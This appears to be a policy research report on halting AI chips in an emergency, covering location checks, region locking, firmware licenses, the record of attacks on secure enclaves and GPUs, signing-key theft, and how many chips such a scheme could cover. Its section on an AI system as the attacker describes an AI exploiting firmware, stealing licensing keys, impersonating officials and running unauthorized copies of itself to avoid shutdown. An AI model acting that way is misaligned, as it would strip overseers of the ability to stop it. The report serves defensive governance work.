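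Location checks alone cannot confirm that a halt succeeded, because a chip that officials have shut down sends no reply, and neither does one that its owner has disconnected from the network and kept running. Designers could avoid this problem by making chips without a license stop computing but still sign replies. Officials would then have to find only the chips that did not reply.

Timing checks also cannot locate a chip before it is installed and connected. Avellar and Grunewald point out that they would therefore miss a chip diverted during shipping or storage. Chips in isolated data centers cannot answer landmarks either, so checking them would require other methods. One is a random return request, in which officials name a chip by serial number and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby embassy or consulate. Another is an inspection, though a determined owner can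 deceive inspectors. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro staged dummy servers with copied serial numbers, and that one of them posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Both methods can uncover smuggling over months but are too slow for a halt within hours.

### Region locking

CAIS Action Fund says that a chip with timing software would keep working as designed even if someone moved it abroad. Region locking would restrict a chip based on its location. Brass and Aarne describe a strict form that disables the chip when nobody can verify its location, and a milder form that slows its links to other chips until the owner gives an explanation. They compare region locking to printers that accept only cartridges sold in their own region. The Chip Security Act, as written, would not require either form.

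No chipmaker is publicly known to have built region locking into an AI chip. To enforce a region lock by itself, a chip would have to track how long ago it last passed a location check, which requires a clock that the owner cannot reset. Alternatively, an authorizer could give the next license only to a chip that had just passed the check. With one-day licenses and no spares, a chip moved abroad would stop within a day, as would a chip whose owner blocked the landmarks used for the check.

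In an emergency, the authorizer could halt the chips by withholding licenses, as in any other licensing scheme. It would not need to know each chip's exact location. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a FlexHEG device could contact the landmarks itself, work out its position and prove only that it is in an allowed area.

False alarms limit how quickly region locking could act. If network trouble caused 1 percent of checks to fail, a single round of checks on 100,000 chips in permitted locations would wrongly stop 1,000. Waiting for three failures in a row would cut the chance of wrongly stopping any one chip to one in a million, if failures were independent. With checks every six hours, however, a smuggled chip would run for 12 to 18 hours before it failed three times. Failures also tend to happen at the same time, since one damaged cable could cut off a whole building. The unsigned outline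 recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before flagging a chip, and using automatic throttling only after thorough testing.

That caution makes sense for smuggling, where a wrong decision hurts a lawful customer and a day's delay does little harm. In a takeoff, an authorizer would not want to wait for a pattern to emerge. The authorizer could set a stricter rule in advance for the largest clusters, which have good network connections and could have landmarks nearby, and accept more false alarms there.

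### Chips at approved sites

Location checks don't reveal what a chip is computing, so a chip can pass every check while doing the work that officials most want to stop. A company in a restricted country can rent time on a chip in a permitted one. The unsigned outline lists this among the cases its method does not cover, along with chips that a country makes for itself.

Other tools are needed to find out what chips are doing, and these have had little testing against deception. Ansari reports that software trained to recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic has reached 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, in data centers whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work. It also does worse when a developer spreads training across several cloud companies. A power meter can show that a large cluster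 is working hard, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate.

Both methods are better suited to detecting training than detecting a finished AI system in operation. If such a system ran unauthorized copies of itself in a registered data center, the chips would still respond to every landmark on time, and officials would have to learn of the danger from the operator or the system's victims.

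## Security record: tampering with chips and stealing keys

A location check is reliable only if nobody can copy the chip's signing key, and a license works only if the chip's owner cannot bypass the license check or obtain licenses the authorizer did not mean to issue. No AI chip is publicly known to check licenses, so the closest evidence comes from chipmakers' protections for similar hardware, many of which attackers have bypassed. How much such a failure would affect a halt depends on who the attacker is and how many chips one successful attack unlocks.

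### Who would try

Smugglers and companies avoiding the rules want cheap computing, so they will give up if defeating the lock costs more than the chip is worth. Ansari expects them to look for mistakes in firmware and license checks instead of opening the chip. He thinks chipmakers can stop them by properly enforcing existing techniques such as secure boot. But he quotes RAND's finding that the H100's security features do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack.

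A well-funded private group could afford laboratory work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* treats a secret billion-dollar project as its main opponent, and such a project could spend $100,000 on each of 10,000 chips. Petrie expects the small size of modern circuits to help defenders, because most of the common tools for editing a finished chip are too coarse for the newest chips. This advantage may shrink. O'Gara and colleagues note that microscopes and circuit-editing tools are getting cheaper, and that the equipment chipmakers use to find faults also helps attackers.

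The hardest opponent is a state that has the chips and does not care about being discovered. It may have specialist laboratories and know of unpublished weaknesses in cryptography. Its companies may even have helped to design or manufacture the chip. Petrie calls this the "ambitious" threat model, but he designed his system first for secret private projects.

### One chip or all of them

If an attack costs *F* to develop and *c* per chip to carry out, unlocking *n* chips costs *F* + *cn*. At $50,000 of laboratory work per chip, unlocking 10,000 chips costs $500 million plus development. If the attack is a program that exploits a firmware bug, *c* is close to zero and the inventor can give the program to anyone. A halt can still work if laboratory attacks unlock a few hundred chips, but a program that unlocks every chip of one model could end the authorizer's control of that model overnight.

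Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. He worries more about a state inserting a hidden weakness during design, packaging or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would then have it. As a defense, Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the growing complexity of chips makes it harder for attackers to find security features and for inspectors to find planted weaknesses.

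Physical attacks can still scale if the protection on each chip is weak enough to make each attack simple. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centers. If an attack took 15 minutes per eight-chip server, one crew working around the clock could attack 10,000 chips (1,250 servers) in 13 days, and ten crews could do it in about 31 hours.

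Using several different chip designs would limit the damage from attacks that do scale, because a flaw in one design would unlock only some of the chips. O'Gara and colleagues also see an advantage in how quickly AI chips go out of date. They assume a working life of about three years, or a new generation every two years. An attacker might have to start again with each generation if the chipmaker fixed the old flaws.

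### What happened to earlier protections

Petrie compares firmware licensing to Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, which is a discouraging precedent. Nvidia introduced the limit in February 2021 on the RTX 3060, a gaming card, to cut its Ethereum mining speed by about half. Within three weeks of the card going on sale, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit. It withdrew the driver, but people who had downloaded it could keep using it. By May 2022, mining software could run most of the restricted cards at full speed. Neither method required opening the card.

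Mining programs could evade the limit by disguising themselves, which would not work against a license check. The driver mistake is more relevant, because a chipmaker could make the same kind of mistake with licensing firmware.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which create a trusted execution environment on Intel processors, have a longer record. Ansari calls SGX's history "cautionary" and lists repeated flaws, including Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, which researchers published between 2018 and 2020. All three worked through software, and Intel issued updates against them, but updates protect only the machines that receive them. In August 2024 a researcher claimed to have extracted one of the root keys on which SGX depends. Intel (2024) replied that he had physical access to machines that lacked fixes for known flaws, some of which dated back to 2017. In a licensing scheme,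 owners who wanted to break the lock would also have physical access to their machines and would leave them without fixes.

Researchers then turned to physical attacks on confidential computing, in which cloud companies rent out machines with trusted execution environments that hide customers' data from the companies themselves. On September 30, 2025, The Hacker News reported Battering RAM, an attack that used a $50 device to get past protections on Intel and AMD server processors. WireTap, published the same day, extracted a signing key from an Intel machine in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that relies on such processors. TEE.fail followed in October and worked on newer processors at the same cost. It took about 15 minutes according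 to the essay, but three minutes according to a report quoted in Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

With a stolen key, the TEE.fail researchers forged an attestation report that passed at Intel's highest level of trust despite containing nonsensical values. According to The Hacker News (2025), they could also use stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's confidential computing and run an AI program without the protection its user expected. They did not have to break into the GPU, because Nvidia's GPUs rely on the server's main processor to support their attestation. Nvidia says that each Blackwell GPU has its own private key, fused in at manufacture and never exposed to software, but this does not protect the main processor.

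Neither Intel nor AMD treated these attacks as flaws to repair. Intel classed physical attacks of this kind as out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD gave the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for not planning a mitigation. AMD has made exceptions. In December 2025 it released fixes for another attack that needs physical access, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though the attack lay outside its threat model.

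Three findings from 2026 show that newer hardware and restricted physical access have not solved the problem. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack that gave a dishonest cloud company access to protected memory on AMD servers and let it forge attestation reports. It needed no physical access and succeeded every time. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) appears to cover the same flaw and lists server processor fixes dated late 2025, months before the details came out. In September, SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reported an attack that needed a device costing under $200, brief physical access and control of the server's software. No simple software patch can fix it. The same month, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) covered GPUThor, a software attack on four Nvidia workstation cards. It defeated the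 error-correcting memory that Nvidia had recommended for a year as protection against such attacks.

| Attack | Physical access needed? | Reported cost or time | Did a patch close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of Nvidia's mining limit, 2021–22 | No | First failure within three weeks; full speed on most cards after about 14 months | No |
| Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, 2018–20 | No | Research projects | Yes, on updated machines |
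| Battering RAM, 2025 | Yes | $50 | No |
| WireTap, 2025 | Yes | Under $1,000 and 45 minutes | No |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Yes | Under $1,000; 3 to 15 minutes | No |
| Fabricked, 2026 | No | Succeeded every time | Yes, on updated machines |
| DDRop, 2026 | Yes, briefly | Under $200 | No |
| GPUThor, 2026 | No | Software only | None reported |

Updates closed several of the software flaws in this record but hardly any of the physical ones. Cloud customers can tolerate the remaining physical flaws because a large cloud company has guards and a reputation to lose. Schneier objects that these protections are supposed to stop precisely the people who have physical access. His objection is stronger for licensing, because the guards work for the owner whom the license is meant to restrain.

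### What these failures would mean for a license

None of these attacks would give an owner a valid license, because the chip holds only the authorizer's public key. This makes a license check smaller and easier to defend than a machine full of customers' data.

Someone with a stolen attestation key could fake a chip's location, or falsely report that the chip had installed new firmware or used up its earlier licenses. An authorizer would then be wrong about which chips it could stop, and might discover the error only during a halt. Researchers have found that genuine attestation can also mislead. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes tests of seven ways of tying an attestation report to an internet connection. None of them prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, because the reports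 cover what software is running but not where it is running.

DDRop makes a processor keep reading old data as if it were current. An owner would want to do the same to a license meter, which is a good reason never to let the meter leave the chip's own protected memory. An AI chip's main memory sits in the same package as the chip, so a device made to fit between a server's memory module and its socket would not work there. But an owner with physical access might still be able to read that memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its main memory nor its direct links to other GPUs, even in confidential mode, and that the B100, from the next generation, encrypts both.

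Researchers have published less on breaking GPUs than on breaking server processors, which could make GPUs seem more secure than they are. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (He, Yang and colleagues) describes Nvidia's confidential computing as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Few outsiders have been able to test it thoroughly, and no one has yet had the motive to break it that a license requirement would create.

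Chipmakers can revoke a stolen attestation key by telling everyone who checks reports to reject it. After the TEE.fail researchers built a program that issued false reports on request, Intel updated its revocation lists and asked everyone to use versions from after November 9, twelve days after the attack became public. It warned that anyone using an old copy would still accept the false reports. Twelve days is fast for the security industry, which often takes months, but it is longer than many of the halts that licensing is supposed to make possible.

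### Stolen keys and insiders

The most valuable targets are private keys kept off the chip. Someone who stole the authorizer's key could sign unlimited licenses for every chip that accepts that key, without touching any hardware. With the manufacturer's firmware key, a thief could sign firmware that has no license check, and secure boot would accept it as genuine. Security blocks would still work after the theft of the firmware key, because they are circuits and don't run firmware, but they wouldn't stop someone who had the authorizer's key.

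Nvidia has already had less dangerous keys stolen. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into the company's systems and demanded, among other things, that it remove the mining limit. The group leaked two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which companies use to mark Windows software as genuine, and criminals soon used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows would still load drivers signed with them. The thieves are not known to have obtained the key for GPU firmware. But the breach shows that a determined group can steal signing keys from the company most licensing proposals depend on, and that an expired key can still be useful to a thief if the machines that check it accept it.

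Petrie would split the signing power, use different keys for different batches of chips, and strictly control access to the rooms that hold the keys. Splitting the signing power also protects against insiders. The Ritual engineer's essay ranks attacks by how easily people can keep them quiet. Fitting a device to a server in a guarded data center involves several people who know about it, any of whom might report it. But a single employee with the right privileges could alter firmware before the company signs it, possibly without anyone else noticing. Requiring two or more people to approve each release makes that harder.

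Governments can also act as insiders. A US national security letter lets officials demand records from a company and forbid it to tell its customers, and the essay counts more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. The essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they sell and that a government could compel them to hand over those keys. If a chipmaker kept copies of its AI chips' private keys, its home government could perhaps impersonate any of those chips, anywhere in the world. Governments that distrusted each other would want proof that the factory had destroyed its copies, or would want to divide the signing keys among several countries so that no single legal order could reach enough of them.

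### Destroyed keys and forged shutdowns

An attacker who wants to stop chips rather than run them need only destroy every copy of the keys. If licenses lasted one day and there were no spare licenses, every licensed chip would then stop within a day. To prevent this, the authorizer would have to restore a surviving backup in less time than a license lasts. More backups make the keys harder to destroy but easier to steal. Splitting a key into shares reduces this conflict. If any three of five shares can sign, an attacker must steal three to use the key or destroy three to disable it.

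An attacker could halt lawful users for a day without destroying anything, perhaps to extort money or to cripple a rival's economy in a war. In a scheme based on shutdown commands, the attacker would have to forge a command, using either the signing key or a flaw in the way chips check commands. Requiring several governments to sign each command would make forgery harder, but it would also make real commands harder to send. A licensing scheme has no shutdown command to forge, but the attacker can halt chips by keeping licenses from reaching them, for example by overloading the authorizer's servers or cutting its network connections, which is easier than forging a signature. As with an accidental outage, the remedies are longer licenses, which slow a legitimate halt, or more signing centers, which give thieves more targets.

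Data centers are not always well defended against this sort of disruption. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a scan by the security company Lava, which found more than 2,000 servers with an Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet without a password. The servers reported on more than 12,000 GPUs. On about a quarter of the servers, a stranger could have crashed the tool and perhaps slowed the AI work running there. Nvidia rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 for severity and published a bulletin in July 2026. Crashing the monitoring tool does not stop a GPU, but the software that fetches licenses would run on the same servers, under the same administrators, and crashing that software at the right moment would stop the GPU.

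Protection against tampering can shut down lawful users' chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an enclosure designed to react to intrusion will sometimes give false alarms, and that even a low rate of them would disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If one chip in 10,000 had a false alarm each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would have ten a year. Each would be an annoyance if the chip only had to restart, but expensive if the enclosure destroyed it.

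### An AI system as the attacker

Petrie's threat model includes only human attackers, but in a takeoff the most capable attacker may be an AI system running on the chips that officials want to stop. On September 1, 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 rules reserved that level for a model that could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on them from a general instruction. The rating is OpenAI's own judgment, and no one has publicly tested Astra against the firmware of an AI chip.

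AI systems have also done much of the work in real attacks. In one hacking campaign, AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and people stepped in only at critical points, according to an Anthropic analysis cited by VentureBeat. Using AI lowers the cost *F* and time of developing an attack, which matters most for attacks that unlock every chip at once. A capable AI system might need only days to find a software flaw that would take a skilled team a year.

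An AI attacker cannot open a server or edit a circuit without human helpers or robots, and it may have neither during the first hours of an emergency at a cooperative company. At such a company, a flaw like Fabricked, which works entirely through software, is a serious threat, while the physical attacks of 2025 hardly matter. If the chips' owner sides with the AI system, as a state in an AI race might, officials face both kinds of attack.

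An AI system could also attack the people and offices that issue the licenses. It might break into the authorizer's network, impersonate an official or persuade an employee to sign something. It could start before an emergency. According to accounts of the Hugging Face incident, the agents' activity began about two months before OpenAI traced the attack to them. A system that spent two months looking for signing keys could have unlimited licenses by the time anybody decided to withhold them. The authorizer can reduce this risk by keeping its signing hardware off the internet and off any machine that runs an AI system, though this again makes frequent licenses harder to issue.

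Patching would be too slow a defense. Server makers had to pass AMD's fixes on to their customers as updates to each machine, and in an emergency the owner, or an AI system controlling the owner's servers, could decline to install such updates. Whatever protects the license check has to be right before the takeoff begins. O'Gara and colleagues suggest keeping the number of components that need defending small and using formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a design behaves as specified. A check that only compares a signature and counts down is a good candidate for such a proof, unlike an entire GPU's firmware.

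Defenders can use the same AI systems. A chipmaker with early access to a model like Astra could use it to search the licensing firmware for flaws before anyone else could, and repeat the search with each new model. This favors the defense if chipmakers do the work and the models that test the firmware are as capable as those that later attack it. In a fast takeoff, the attacking model would be newer and stronger than any that had tested the firmware.

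### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several strengths of protection. A tamper-proof chip is one that no relevant attacker has the ability or budget to alter. A tamper-resistant chip is one that only some attackers have the means to alter. A tamper-evident chip does not prevent tampering, but an inspector can detect it quickly and cheaply. A chip or enclosure can also be tamper-respondent, meaning it reacts to an intrusion, for instance by erasing its keys.

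Ansari thinks an international treaty should aim for tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections. A country that altered its AI chips would leave marks that inspectors could find later, and the fear of discovery would deter it. He thinks the protection need not be perfect, as long as attacking chips costs companies and private groups more than obeying the rules, and states cannot tamper with them unnoticed.

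His standard suits a treaty that operates over years but not a halt within hours, because a broken seal that an inspector discovers months later does not stop the chip in the meantime. An emergency halt needs chips that stay locked, while the owner is trying to open them, until somebody can cut the power or the danger has passed. Their resistance can therefore be measured in time, as it is for safes, which manufacturers already have rated by how many minutes they withstand an expert with tools.

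Suppose an owner needs 10,000 working chips within a 30-day takeoff and starts unlocking them on the first day, at about 333 a day. If each chip took a skilled crew a full day, the owner would need more than 300 crews, which few organizations could assemble at short notice. An owner who started two years earlier would need to unlock only about 14 a day, which perhaps 14 crews could do.

Tamper evidence helps against owners who start tampering early, because inspectors who visited every few months could find opened enclosures or altered chips before an emergency, while there was still time to respond. A halt would therefore rely on inspections to prevent owners from preparing in secret, and on tamper resistance during the emergency itself. The servers that researchers opened in 2025 resisted tampering for only minutes.

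## Field data: how many chips could be disabled

Even an unbreakable lock would stop only the chips that have it. No chipmaker has publicly put a disablement mechanism into an AI chip, so an authorizer could stop none of the world's chips today by withholding licenses. How quickly that share could rise depends on when chipmakers start adding the mechanism, how fast new chips outnumber old ones, and how many chips come from companies outside the scheme.

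### The schedule since 2024

In January 2024, CNAS estimated that protected chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four years to deploy. A firm that started that month would have finished development between mid-2025 and January 2028, but no firm is known to have started. If one began at the end of 2026, its first protected chips would appear between mid-2028 and the end of 2030.

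Nothing published since then has shortened the estimate, and Ansari repeated it in April 2026. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool reached more than 100,000 GPUs within a year of its announcement, so a chipmaker can distribute monitoring software quickly, but that tool cannot stop a chip. Petrie's firmware license, with its twelve-month schedule, is still the only faster route, but it is easier to attack.

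Ansari adds that developing a mechanism would take about as long as a few manufacturers will continue to dominate advanced chips. If production spreads before the mechanism is ready, governments will have to persuade or compel more companies to use it.

### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Four years of deployment may be longer than necessary, because chip sales are growing fast. If the world's installed computing power grows by a factor *g* each year, every new chip carries the mechanism and all the old chips stay in use, then the old chips' share of computing power after *t* years is 1/*g<sup>t</sup>*. If *g* is 2.5, that share is 40 percent after one year, 16 percent after two and 6 percent after three.

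The latest estimates of *g* are close to that. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI chips and models, found that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Its analyst Jason Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing power grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Li's figure fits the formula better because it covers every AI chip sold to date, not just each quarter's sales. An older Epoch AI estimate was 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

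| Yearly growth (*g*) | Where the figure comes from | Legacy share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Illustration of a slump in chip sales | 67% | 44% | 30% |
| 2.5 | Quarterly sales since 2024 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2.6 | All chips sold, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 38% | 15% | 6% |
| 3.3 | All chips sold, older estimate | 30% | 9% | 3% |

With *g* at 2.6, the legacy share after four years would be about 2 percent. If 10 percent were acceptable, deployment would take under two and a half years instead of four. With chips that first appeared in mid-2028, the legacy share would fall to 10 percent in late 2030. With firmware licenses on all new chips from the end of 2027, it would do so in the first half of 2030. Both dates are well after mid-2028, when AI would be automating research projects that last months, according to extrapolations that Chan and colleagues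 cite.

Legacy chips' share of the capacity to run AI agents falls faster, because recent designs have much better memory and connections. Li's headline figure is 4.6-fold annual growth in this capacity. At that rate, legacy chips would have 22 percent of it after one year and 1 percent after three. But Epoch AI expects growth to slow, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the same data. Moving from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300 multiplied each chip's agent capacity by eight, while the next move, to the VR200, should multiply it by about 2.2.

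The formula assumes that sales continue. Many proposals for a pause in AI development would also restrict the production or sale of chips. If governments stopped sales before the mechanism had spread, the legacy share would stop falling.

### From a share to a number of chips

Analysts add up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites an Epoch AI total of 20 million H100-equivalents, close to the 22 million that Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies for the end of 2025. Multiplying 20 million by 2.6 gives about 52 million at the end of 2026.

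This figure is rough because most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be off by half in either direction, and its total covers only the five largest designers. The number of physical chips is smaller, since most newer chips each count as more than one H100.

If every chip sold from January 2027 carried a mechanism, 52 million H100-equivalents already sold would lack one. That is 520 times the 100,000 H100s that O'Gara and colleagues give as an example of a frontier developer's supply. By the end of 2029 these older chips would make up only 6 percent of the world's computing power, but their number would fall only as they wore out. If the first chips with a mechanism arrived in mid-2028 instead, and growth continued at 2.6-fold a year, about 220 million H100-equivalents would already be in use without one.

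It is uncertain how long these chips would stay in use. If chips lasted three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, nearly all those sold before mid-2028 would be out of use by mid-2031. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running, and it does not subtract retired chips from its totals. Recent prices also suggest that owners keep old hardware while computing power is scarce. Tom's Hardware reports that servers with the A100, a five-year-old chip, have tripled in price (*Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*). Firmware updates could bring some of these chips into a licensing scheme, but only if owners install the updates.

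### Chips from other makers

Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's account for much of the rest. Google and Amazon design their chips mainly for their own data centers. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 Google chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. A license that Nvidia built into its chips would not affect Google's or Amazon's.

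If a share *s* of new computing power carries the mechanism, the uncovered share after *t* years is 1/*g<sup>t</sup>* + (1 − *s*)(1 − 1/*g<sup>t</sup>*). The first term is the share from legacy chips, and the second is the share from new chips whose makers did not join.

| New computing power with the mechanism | Uncovered after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38% | 15% | 6% |
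| 95% | 42% | 19% | 10% |
| 60% (roughly Nvidia alone) | 63% | 49% | 43% |

If only Nvidia took part, more than two-fifths of the world's computing power would remain uncovered however long governments waited. The other large American designers would therefore have to take part too, and export rules might not be enough to compel them. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States, where a mechanism required only on exported chips would not cover it.

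An American scheme could not cover Chinese-designed chips, because only their makers can sign firmware for them. Chinese chipmakers' output is small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. If Nvidia supplied 60 percent of the 32 million or so H100-equivalents added in 2026, Huawei would supply at most about 800,000. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one.

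That hardly changes the totals above in percentage terms. But 800,000 H100-equivalents would fill eight clusters of 100,000, and they belong to companies in the country most likely to race the United States. Huawei also says its next AI chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of plan, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). Stopping these chips in an emergency would require Beijing to agree either to build in its own mechanism or to have the power cut.

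### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have also taken Nvidia chips out of reach of American officials. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's. Epoch AI used two methods to reach it. One takes the chips that criminal charges and press investigations describe as leaving legal supply chains and scales up for undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000.

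The two methods agree, which is reassuring but not decisive, because both depend heavily on guesses. Known cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10 to 80 percent.

Some of the known cases are also disputed, including the second-largest, which involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia's auditors could not find about 50,000 of them in late 2025. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them in additional warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI counted the missing chips as 111,000 H100-equivalents, so if Nvidia is right, the total across known cases falls by about two-fifths.

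Prosecutors have so far alleged much more than they have proved. Their largest case accuses people linked to Super Micro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors explicitly allege in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that authorities in Taiwan accuse nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers, of which 74 arrived. At eight chips per server, those 74 held about 600 chips.

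Isabel Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* provides a separate check by comparing Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips for $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would equal roughly 100,000 chips through Malaysia alone.

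The research firm SemiAnalysis has the highest estimate. It believes that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. Tom's Hardware converted this to as many as 1.5 million B200 chips by assuming that all the power goes to the chips. Epoch AI notes that an AI data center usually draws about twice as much power as its chips. If the SemiAnalysis figure covers whole data centers, the estimate would be closer to 750,000 chips.

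Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and put diversion at under half a percent in recent court cases. Court cases include only what prosecutors have found, so the figure is better read as a minimum. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's chips into China. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, with regret, that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

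Huang denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold chips to smugglers, and said he had seen no proof against Megaspeed. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he says chips leak "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that he also testified that no company could stop smuggling alone. The admission confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't help to choose between the estimates. It also shows a practical problem for an authorizer, because Nvidia's sales records name the first buyer, who may be several sales away from whoever is running the chip when officials want to stop it.

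Every chip smuggled so far is a legacy chip, so licensing could not disable it. Licensing would work better against future smuggling because it does not depend on knowing where a chip is.

Chinese companies legally rent Nvidia chips in Malaysian and Thai data centers and use them over the internet. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. Although renting weakens export controls, it would not weaken an emergency halt, because the rented chips belong to companies outside China, which would need licenses like anyone else, and local police could enter the buildings.

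### What a few chips can do

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) explains why even a small uncovered share could matter. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. The weights (the numbers that define a model) of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. If each copy needed one eight-chip server, the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could run more than 80,000 copies, and one percent of the 52 million could run 65,000.

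Barnett concludes that governments should stop dangerous models from being trained, because containing them later would mean monitoring even small clusters. He adds that a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy of a trained model, even if it had.

Continuing a takeoff takes more chips than running one copy of an AI system, because a system that speeds up its own development needs to run many copies and test their ideas. Halting 94 percent of the world's computing power would leave such a system with about 6 percent. Barnett makes a related point about models that become more capable when they run for longer. If dangerous results required a great deal of such running, only large clusters could produce them. The remaining chips would then be enough to keep a dangerous system running, and perhaps to let it attack computer networks, but its progress would be much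 slower.

This advantage shrinks as software improves. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Even the lowest estimate is faster than the 2.6-fold growth that dilutes legacy chips. At the 3-fold rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 after three years. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents could support six such training runs at once today and nearly 180 by then, if they still worked. Legacy chips would make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power but could train increasingly dangerous models.

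### Chips that people can switch off by hand

Barnett also gives the best reason to think a halt could reach most computing power without any mechanism inside the chips. The vast majority of it sits in relatively few large data centers, which are easy to find and have power switches. According to Epoch AI, the largest site held 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the record has doubled every seven months. At that pace, the largest site would hold about 1.8 million by the end of 2026. Cutting power to that site would stop nearly three times as much computing power as smugglers had taken to China by the end of 2025.

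If 72 percent of the world's computing power is in the United States, the US government has legal authority over most of it. It could shut down the largest sites within hours if officials had prepared and the operators obeyed. Barnett lists powering off or disconnecting chips as a last resort, with inspectors from rival states confirming that they are off. This would also stop every other service running on those chips. Withholding a license would do the same unless the chip can distinguish between uses.

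Licenses would be most useful where officials have no such access. The clearest examples are smuggled chips and Chinese designs, but an American mechanism would reach those among the last, if at all. In the first years it would mostly cover new chips at registered data centers, where someone could already cut the power. The clearest gain would be at medium-sized sites abroad, such as those renting out chips in Malaysia, where the owner is known but the local government may be slow to act.

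Barnett thinks governments can track new chips much more easily than chips already sold, because so few factories make them. He warns that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips and refuse to open military data centers to inspectors. Chips stockpiled before the licensing mechanism existed would never need a license. Their owners would be the least likely to switch them off on request, so governments would need to start tracking sales before announcing a plan to require licenses.

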